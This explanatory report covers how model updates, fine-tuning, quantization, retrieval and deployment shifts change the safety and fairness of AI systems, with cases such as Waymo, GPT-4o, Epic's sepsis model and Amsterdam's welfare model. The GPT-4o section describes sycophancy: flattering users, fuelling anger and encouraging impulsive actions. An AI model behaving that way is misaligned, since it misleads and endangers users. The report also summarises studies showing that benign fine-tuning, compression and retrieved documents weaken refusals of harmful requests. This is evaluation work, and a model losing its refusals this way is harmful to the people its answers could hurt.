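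A company can also deal with a bad update by using the system in fewer situations until it has a fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined to suspend service. Koopman argued that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating domain.

### Entanglement

Programmers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing software into modules that exchange data in agreed ways. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that this works less well with machine learning. A learned model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. They called this entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". The principle also applies to the choice of training data and the training settings.

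Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of infection from two blood tests that carry similar information, and gives them equal weight. The maker of one test improves it. When the hospital retrains the model, most of the weight moves to the better test, and predictions improve on average. But they get worse for patients who had only the unchanged test.

Entanglement can also cause a correction to introduce a fault. Suppose one model in a car overestimates the distance to obstacles by ten metres, and a second model, trained on its output, has learned to subtract ten. If an engineer fixes the first model but not the second, the car will treat every obstacle as ten metres closer than it is and may brake for no reason. If the first model had underestimated the distance instead, the same repair would make the car brake too late. Sculley and colleagues warn that chains of corrections like this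 can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

In the Waymo case, the feature that kept cars out of the way depended on predictions from another part of the software. The filing gives no figures, but the feature might, for example, move the car when the estimated chance that the car is blocking a bus exceeds 50%. If the old method gave 30% for a bus loading children and the new one gives 60%, a feature that never acted in this situation now acts every time. Comparing the feature's code before and after the update would show no difference. Testing the new predictions for average accuracy might not reveal the problem either, since they could be better for nearly every other kind of vehicle.

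The slogan is too strong to take literally. Many updates leave almost all of a system's behaviour unchanged, and engineers can contain some effects, for example with a fixed rule that keeps the car stopped while a stop arm is out. Such a rule depends on detecting the arm correctly, as the January incident showed. But engineers can't tell from the size of an edit how much behaviour it will change, so they have to run both versions and compare them.

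### Negative flips

Average accuracy is a poor way to compare a model with its updated version. Suppose the old model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The update fixes 50 of those mistakes but gets 30 other cases wrong that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92% despite these 30 new mistakes, which are called negative flips.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
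| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The new version makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases, down from 100, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If each case is a patient and each mistake does harm, 20 fewer patients are harmed overall, but 30 are harmed who would have been fine under the old version. The two accuracy figures do not show this, because they would be the same if the update had fixed 20 mistakes and caused none, or fixed all 100 and caused 80 new ones.

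Negative flips can also make a system less fair. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 people belong to group A and 200 to group B, and that the old model is 90% accurate for both. If 24 of the 30 flips are in group B but only four of the 50 repairs are, accuracy rises to 95% for group A and drops to 80% for group B. The developer can truthfully report that the new model is more accurate overall, but the update has created a fairness gap of 15 percentage points between the groups.

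To measure flips, a developer runs both versions on the same cases with known answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Sijie Yan and colleagues, 2021) used the negative flip rate, which is the number of flips divided by all cases, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019) proposed a related score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 870 out of 900, or about 97%. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the developer has to repeat each question to separate real flips from chance.

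A large test set can still miss flips in rare situations. If an update makes a car fail in 2% of its encounters with stopped school buses, a tester needs about 150 such encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A random sample of ordinary driving may contain hardly any, so the tester has to collect these encounters deliberately.

Developers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues used a method they called focal distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old one got right. They also found that using a group of models as the reference could reduce flips further without making the new model less accurate. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to the training objective. With either method, a model that stays too close to its predecessor has less room to improve.

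In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues studied how companies usually adapt a general language model to a task, which is by training a small set of extra weights called an adapter. When the general model changed, the adapted versions produced negative flips even though the training procedure for the task stayed the same. The researchers trained a further adapter to keep the new version compatible with the old one. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the move from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most of them remained even in the best case.

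The 30 flips matter even though the update does more good than harm, because mistakes differ in seriousness and a developer can often avoid some of the flips while keeping most of the repairs. Accepting all 30 would be reasonable if the only choice were between the two versions and all mistakes were equally serious. People also learn where a system is reliable. A doctor who has found a model trustworthy for one kind of patient may stop checking those predictions, and so miss errors that an update introduces. Bansal and colleagues showed that, for this reason, an update that makes a model more accurate can make the person and model perform worse as a team.

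Under Koopman's stricter standard, robotaxis should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, so fewer crashes elsewhere cannot make up for passing stopped school buses. Deciding how finely to divide situations is difficult, because any driver, human or automated, will do badly in some sufficiently narrow category. Stopping for a school bus is an easier case because the law already singles it out.

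### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

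The company had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change was to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. As with the Therac-25's missing interlocks, part of the danger came from weakening a safeguard against a known problem.

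The update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. A model that tells people what they want to hear would be expected to please users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured it. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

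OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to the end of its repair. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI's fault affected a very large number of conversations and was easy for users to spot, while Waymo first had to find the cause of a rare event. A company can also restore an old version quickly only if it has kept that version working and can do without the update's improvements.

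Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem with the April update, but the promise to take testers' unease seriously is likely to matter more for side effects that nobody has thought to measure.

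## How do tuning, compression and retrieval alter a language model's safety and bias?

OpenAI tested and updated its own model, but many companies build products on a language model that someone else trained. They may train it further on their own examples, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or connect it to a collection of documents. Companies routinely make these changes, usually after the original developer has finished its safety tests.

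Most experiments on such changes measure refusals. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as violent crime. To see whether a change has weakened this training, researchers send a model several hundred harmful requests before and after the change and compare the share it answers, called the rate of harmful compliance.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

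Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small adapter instead.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data could be enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) recount in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. A company that fine-tunes a model to be more useful to its customers can therefore accidentally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Filtering out harmful training examples won't prevent this, because the data contains none.

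Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight publicly downloadable chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights each, using five harmless datasets. Three datasets contained general instructions, including coding tasks, and two contained maths problems or medical questions. They then sent each version 288 harmful requests and had an AI judge label the answers. The table shows harmful compliance for four of the models after LoRA training on 1,600 examples, with ranges across datasets and repeated runs.

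| Model | Before | After general instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |

Across all eight models, LoRA fine-tuning on general instructions raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in 63 of 72 runs, and by less in the other nine. Training on maths or medical questions made little difference, except that the maths problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, and one version of Llama answered 84% of the harmful requests afterwards.

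### Why refusals weaken

A fine-tuned model might answer harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. Cao and colleagues tested these explanations with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probe on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

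At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. It worked less well at the last step before the answer begins, where the gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless requests shrank relative to the spread of the scores. The median gap was 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. So the information that a request is harmful was still in the model, but it was weaker by the time the answer started.

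A probe shows what information a model contains, which may differ from what the model uses. Some of the fading is also unrelated to safety, since a probe for request length got worse at the same step. But the length probe's decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised some models' compliance with harmful requests from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They then copied internal activity between the safe and fine-tuned versions, one layer at a time, and found that the final layers had the most control over whether the model refused. They also measured how sensitive each ability was to small changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose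 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

Roh and colleagues saw the same split in models that take spoken requests. The part that processes sound stayed fixed during fine-tuning, and the models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. They thought text models lost both abilities, but Cao and colleagues found evidence against this, at least in the text models they tested.

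### How far developers can offset the damage

If a model can still recognise harmful requests, restoring its refusals should take fairly little work. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored refusals, and that a fixed refusal-style opening halved harmful compliance without changing the weights. Preventing the damage was harder. LoRA and a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights both helped, but they protected less as the amount of training data grew.

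A company can also choose its training data more carefully. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, estimated how far each harmless example would push a model towards unsafe behaviour. They ranked the examples by this estimate and fine-tuned separate copies of a model, each on 1,000 examples from one of five risk levels. With one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 80% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest group and 5% after training on the safest.

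Guo and colleagues had found that the choice of examples made little difference. Random examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most or least with safety training. The two results are compatible if such conflict is a poor predictor of risk. Wang and colleagues tried several earlier ranking methods, which mostly failed to put the five groups in the right order.

Screening does not always keep a model safe, however. When Wang and colleagues used a Qwen model's scores to choose training data for Llama, Llama still complied with 28% of harmful requests after training on the group scored safest. Roh and colleagues brought the rate close to zero in speech models, either by choosing training examples unlike harmful requests or by adding a written safety instruction when the model was in use.

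A company still has to test the version it plans to release, because the result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run three times with different random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples. Harmful compliance differed between repeats by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In Roh and colleagues' tests on one dataset of spoken questions, fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples raised harmful compliance in 15 of 18 comparisons and slightly lowered it in three. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the measured safety of 150 fine-tuned versions of two models also varied with training length and the amount of randomness in the answers.

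Whether tuning appears to make a model less safe also depends on the measure of safety. A model can answer a harmful request without doing harm, for example by explaining how to stay safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model that became more compliant over five rounds of training while its answers became less harmful. Counting only refusals would have suggested that the model was getting less safe.

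### Compression and stereotypes

The usual way to compress a language model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, a 4-bit number 16 and a 3-bit number only 8. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. But quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value, which introduces billions of small errors.

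In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested how these errors affect stereotyping. They took three models at five levels of precision, from 16 bits down to 3, and asked each version 12,148 questions from the BBQ test. Each question concerns people from different groups but leaves out the information needed to answer it, so the right answer is always "unknown". A question might mention an older and a younger colleague and ask which is bad with computers.

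The researchers asked every question five times. They called a question unbiased if the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer, and newly biased if a compressed version chose it at least once. They also measured how badly the models predicted ordinary text (their perplexity), a standard check on compressed models.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly biased at 8 bits | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
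| Newly biased at 4 bits | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Newly biased at 3 bits | 6.0% | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | 4.0% | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| Rise in perplexity at 3 bits | 27.5% | 10.2% | 83.3% |

Some questions would probably count as newly biased even without compression, because the models' answers vary between runs. But the 8-bit figures suggest that this variation accounts for less than 1% of the questions, so compression to 3 bits does have an effect.

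Rath and Maliakkal argue that perplexity does not reveal the damage. They write in their abstract that it rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but in their results this is true only of Mistral. At 3 bits perplexity rose enough for an engineer to notice, but the size of the rise was a poor guide to the amount of new bias. Mistral had the smallest rise but almost three times Qwen's share of newly biased questions.

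The compressed models may partly have been guessing. On questions where the 16-bit models had almost always chosen the stereotype, the rate fell from 96% to 71% in the 3-bit versions. Random guessing among three possible answers would move the rate on every question towards one third, raising it where it had been low and lowering it where it had been high. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's overall rate of stereotyped answers rose above one third.

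Milder compression may have little effect on bias. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) applied five 8-bit and 4-bit quantization methods to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They conclude that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety", but many of their fairness results show small changes in both directions. On one stereotype test, Qwen's overall score improved under all five methods. The clearest changes were in Gemma, whose score on a test of bias in detecting toxic comments fell under one method and rose under another. They also propose finding the weights that matter most for fairness and safety and keeping those at full precision.

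### Compression and refusals

Compression can weaken a model's refusals even when the quality of its other answers holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while answer quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, so testing quality alone could have missed the drop in refusals.

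The number of bits does not explain these failures by itself. Seven of the nine occurred with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit formats that made up only 11 of the 51 combinations. With a different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, refusals changed by less than three points in all six models. So a company can't assume that its 4-bit version of a model is safe just because someone else tested a 4-bit version.

Kadadekar had AI judges label the answers and did not check their labels against human ones. Two judges agreed on about 90% of the labels, and all nine cases remained after switching to the second judge. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a fall of 50 or 60 points, but they matter much more when the measured change is small.

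### When the measurement changes too

A test can report a change that did not happen. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, explain how this works for detectors that look for phrases such as "I can't help". Let π be the true share of requests that a model refuses. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of refusals it catches, and c the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The share of refusals it records is then

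m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If a refusal detector's error rates on refusals and on other answers are the same before and after compression, a detector that works better than chance can make a real change in the refusal rate look smaller, but it can't create or reverse one. If compression changes how a model words its refusals, though, the detector may catch a different share of them, so the recorded rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after compression, and the detector never mistakes another answer for a refusal. If the detector catches 90% of the old refusals but only 80% of the new ones, the recorded rate falls from 54% to 48%.

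Abbas and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to eight models, all with fewer than 2 billion weights. Their first keyword detector missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long introduction. They fixed both problems, had two people label 100 responses, and used those labels to estimate the true rates. When the weights were compressed to 4 bits, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals. Using the human labels, they estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points, or by 3.0 with a different AI classifier in the calculation. The rise in harmful compliance was therefore about half to two-thirds as large as the fall in refusals that the detector recorded. At 8 bits, the models on average refused slightly more often than before compression.

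The estimate of 2.6 points is less certain than its confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.5 implies. The researchers sorted the responses into four groups based on the automated tools' results, and assumed that the true rate of harm within each group was the same before and after compression. If the rate in every group was actually 2.6 points lower after compression, the estimated rise would disappear, and if it was 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. There were too few human labels to show whether the assumption held, and the two people labeling the responses often disagreed before they reconciled their labels. The direction of the change is better supported, because a separate AI classifier and the corrected detector showed the same direction in all eight models.

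On multiple-choice tests, whether a change appears to improve or worsen a model can depend on how the answers are scored. One method measures the probability the model assigns to the words of each answer. Another labels the answers A and B and checks which letter the model picks. On one test of telling true answers from false ones, 4-bit compression raised a model's accuracy by 9.8 points under the first method and lowered it by 13.6 points under the second.

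On multiple-choice questions, small models often pick an answer letter because of its position. The smallest model in the study scored 97.5% when the right answer came first and 0.5% when it came last. Compression changes these position preferences, so a test that uses answer letters can appear to show a change in knowledge or bias when only the preference has changed. In the earlier example, accuracy still fell by 7.3 points after averaging over both answer orders, so the contradiction remained.

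This could affect Rath and Maliakkal's results, because they also asked models to answer with a letter. In Abbas and colleagues' study, one model answered "unknown" to 0.6% of ambiguous BBQ questions by the first method and 48% by the second. Rath and Maliakkal used larger models, though, and Abbas and colleagues did not test whether the problem shrinks as models get larger.

### Adding documents

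Companies often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to give a language model their own information, or information more recent than its training data. A search system finds passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights stay the same, but the text it receives is very different from the bare questions that developers often use in safety tests.

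In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. An AI classifier judged the responses, and two AI models checked whether the paragraphs contained anything unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Some unsafe documents |
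|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe when they were given retrieved documents. Unsafe documents reduced safety the most per question, but they were retrieved for only 5.3% of the questions, so most of the unsafe responses followed safe documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed. Gemma looked safe partly because it was bad at using documents, and it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test.

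An and colleagues read some of the unsafe responses and found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. One model used a passage on how to counter climate change denial to write a misleading speech promoting that denial. Models also added harmful details from their training, even when instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to summarising sources.

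In this experiment the search system chose the documents, so their relevance varied from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled for this by choosing the documents themselves. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- no documents
- documents that include the harmful answer
- documents on the same topic without the answer
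- unrelated, harmless documents

A response counted as unsafe if at least two of three AI judges rated it unsafe. All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi was slightly less safe and Qwen became much more harmful. One Qwen response contained a statement that the documents lacked the information, followed by harmful advice.

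Unrelated documents made every model safer, so extra text alone does not seem to cause the problem. But the models often declined because they couldn't find the answer in those documents, and such a model may well answer once the system retrieves a better one.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also recorded how often the models answered the harmful questions correctly. Qwen's accuracy rose from 16% with no documents to 83% when the documents contained the answer. The judges did not rate every accurate answer as harmful; some described historical events, for example.

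The two studies disagree about how documents that don't contain the answer affect safety. An and colleagues found that such documents made most models less safe, including Llama 3 8B, while the later study, by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, found a large effect only in Qwen. The newer models may be more robust, or the difference may come from the questions, documents and judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their test only once, and their judges agreed with one another only moderately.

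### Larger models and finished products

The most robust effects come from fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning on general instructions reduced refusals to some degree in all eight of Cao and colleagues' models, and documents that contain unsafe information caused harm in every model in both retrieval studies. Compression to 3 bits increased stereotyping in all three models that Rath and Maliakkal tested. The effects of 4-bit compression and of harmless documents depend much more on the model, and the effects of 4-bit compression also depend on the storage format.

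Most of these experiments used small open models, which researchers can alter freely and run cheaply. The largest model in the fine-tuning and compression experiments described here had 32 billion weights, and Abbas and colleagues' largest had 1.7 billion. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. An and colleagues included two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer models have replaced both.

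Larger models may lose less of their safety when trained further. Qwen3 32B lost fewer of its refusals than Qwen3 8B after the same training. But size and commercial backing don't guarantee safety, since GPT-4o gave about three times as many unsafe responses when given safe documents as when given none.

Finished products may be safer or less safe than these test models. Many have separate filters that check requests and answers, which could catch some of the harmful responses that researchers counted. But the experiments mostly made one kind of change at a time, while a company may fine-tune a model, compress it and connect it to documents. Testing each change alone would not show the combined effect.

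## Why can a fair system become unfair in a new place or population?

A model can also become unfair without being updated, fine-tuned or compressed, if it is used on a different population. Suppose a model detects a disease on medical scans in 90% of typical cases and 50% of atypical ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. In testing, 80% of the true cases in both group A and group B are typical, so the model's sensitivity is 82% for each group (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). A hospital then starts using it in a region where group A has the same mix of cases but only 40% of group B's are typical. The model's detection rate for each kind of case hasn't changed, but its sensitivity for group B is now 66%, which leaves a fairness gap of 16 percentage points.

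The hospital could easily overlook this. If group B accounts for a tenth of true cases, overall sensitivity falls only from 82% to 80.4%. Out of 1,000 true cases, the model misses 196 instead of 180, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 16 extra misses are in group B, where misses nearly double from 18 to 34 per 100 true cases.

The model's detection rate is 40 points lower for atypical cases, and group B's share of typical cases is 40 points lower than group A's. Multiplying the two differences gives the gap between the groups, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points. In testing, both groups had the same mix of cases, so the model's weakness on atypical cases didn't produce a gap between them. Testers could have found the weakness by comparing typical with atypical cases, but only if they knew to make that distinction.

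### When fairness is certain to carry over

Theory can guarantee that fairness will carry over to a new setting, but only for certain kinds of change. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions that are sufficient to keep a fairness gap the same. In these conditions, V is the information the model uses, S is the setting, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

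- **Gap in selection rates:** V ⊥ S given A. Within each group, people look the same to the model in both settings.
- **Gaps in sensitivity and false positive rates:** V ⊥ S given Y and A. Within each group, true cases look the same in both settings, and so do non-cases.

In the first section's example, group B's base rate fell. The model still met the condition for sensitivity but not the one for selection rates, so only the selection rates diverged. The scan example fails the condition for sensitivity because group B's true cases look different in the new region. A gap can also stay the same by chance. If group A's share of typical cases had also fallen to 40%, sensitivity would have been 66% for both groups, and the system would have been as fair as before by this measure but less safe.

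A limit on how much the population changes can also guarantee a limit on the gap between groups. Suppose the hospital knows that group A's mix of cases won't change and that group B's share of typical cases will fall by at most 10 points. If the model's detection rates for the two kinds of case stay the same, the gap can't exceed 4 points.

Real changes often break several conditions at once. A new scanner may produce different images and be available mainly to certain groups of patients, who may be healthier or sicker than the rest. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. Developers can sometimes protect fairness by using only the inputs that meet the conditions above, but in one of the medical examples below, this would have left no inputs.

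*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) presents a method for handling one kind of change, a shift in the proportions of different groups in the population. In its example, a model gives a positive result to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate of positive results is 80% − 40% × π. As π goes from zero to one, this rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the most it can change is the gap between the groups. A model whose overall rate stays the same for every π must therefore give both groups positive results at the same rate. The method combines several models, trained on differently weighted data, so that the overall rate varies little as the proportions change. Developers don't need to know the proportions in advance.

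The method assumes that the people within each group, and their outcomes, stay the same. A version for sensitivity assumes that each group's true cases stay the same. Those cases changed in the scan example, so the guarantee would not apply. The assumption also fixes each group's rate, so new proportions could not have widened the gap even without the method. The method provides a small initial gap and a stable overall rate. Taturyan and colleagues regard changing proportions as the main driver of bias in deployment, but other things also changed in both of Schrouff and colleagues' medical examples.

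### Moving a model between American states

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used answers to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey to train models that predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained each model in one state and tested it in the other 49, measuring its accuracy and its gap in selection rates between racial groups. Both measures varied a lot and could get better or worse, so moving a model to a new state does not always make it less fair.

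The researchers then gave each racial group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise selection rates in the home state. In other states, the same cut-offs could produce unequal rates again. Training and correcting a separate model for each state gave slightly higher overall accuracy than using one national model (80.2% versus 79.2%), and both approaches selected Black and white people at almost equal rates.

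Fairness was much more stable over time than across places. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates hardly changed, and models corrected to give equal rates in 2014 still did so in 2018. The researchers don't settle why time mattered less than place. One plausible reason is that the country as a whole changed less in four years than one state differs from another. Ruling out slower drift would require a longer record.

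### A sudden change in hospital patients

A population can also change within weeks. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic, a maker of medical-record software, to warn staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

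Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared a sepsis model's alerts in the third week before the first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model became less accurate, and these counts don't show that it did. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations alone can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would be 14%, not 21%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, more false alarms or both.

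Even correct alerts can be a safety problem if there are more than nurses can handle. Many hospitals had also designed their alert response for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Even before the pandemic, the model, which its developers had built using data from 2013 to 2015, did worse than expected on Michigan's hospital data from 2018 and 2019 (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*).

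### Medical models in new clinics

Schrouff and colleagues compared patient groups directly, using two medical models. One identified skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on about 12,000 cases from two American states, tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia, and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

The other model used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether a stay in intensive care would last more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in general intensive-care units and tested it on patients in the cardiac units of the same Boston hospital.

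| Largest accuracy gap | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Skin model, between age groups | 1.05 points | 12.86 points |
| Intensive-care model, between sexes | 1 point | 2.7 points |
| Intensive-care model, between age groups | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| The same, after a correction for age | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The largest gap in the third row is stable in size, but the model's errors affected different people. Compared with other age groups, patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. An auditor who recorded only the size of the largest gap would have missed this change.

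The correction in the last row adjusted the model's predictions to equalise sensitivity and false positive rates across age groups in the general units. It worked there, but made the model less fair in the cardiac units than it was without any correction.

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then compared the settings one variable at a time. Before each comparison, they weighted the cases so that the influences on that variable matched. For example, they matched patients' age and sex before comparing how common each skin condition was. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common even among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. In intensive care, most differences probably came from the reason for admission, which the model did not have. Neither case met any of the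 conditions for keeping fairness.

These tests can miss changes when the sample is small, and they depend on the diagram being right. They also require data from the new setting, so Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some before choosing a way to make the model fair.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to make a model fair before using it on real people. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrong flag can do harm even if the city later approves the application. Officials decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group.

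Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by three news organisations. One of them, Lighthouse Reports, describes the tests in more detail in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city first ran the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

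The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. Before the pilot, the city announced in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

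The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November.

openresearch.amsterdam, a site that describes the city's evaluation, reports that the Smart Check model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. A direct comparison was impossible because the model had replaced the old screening during the pilot.

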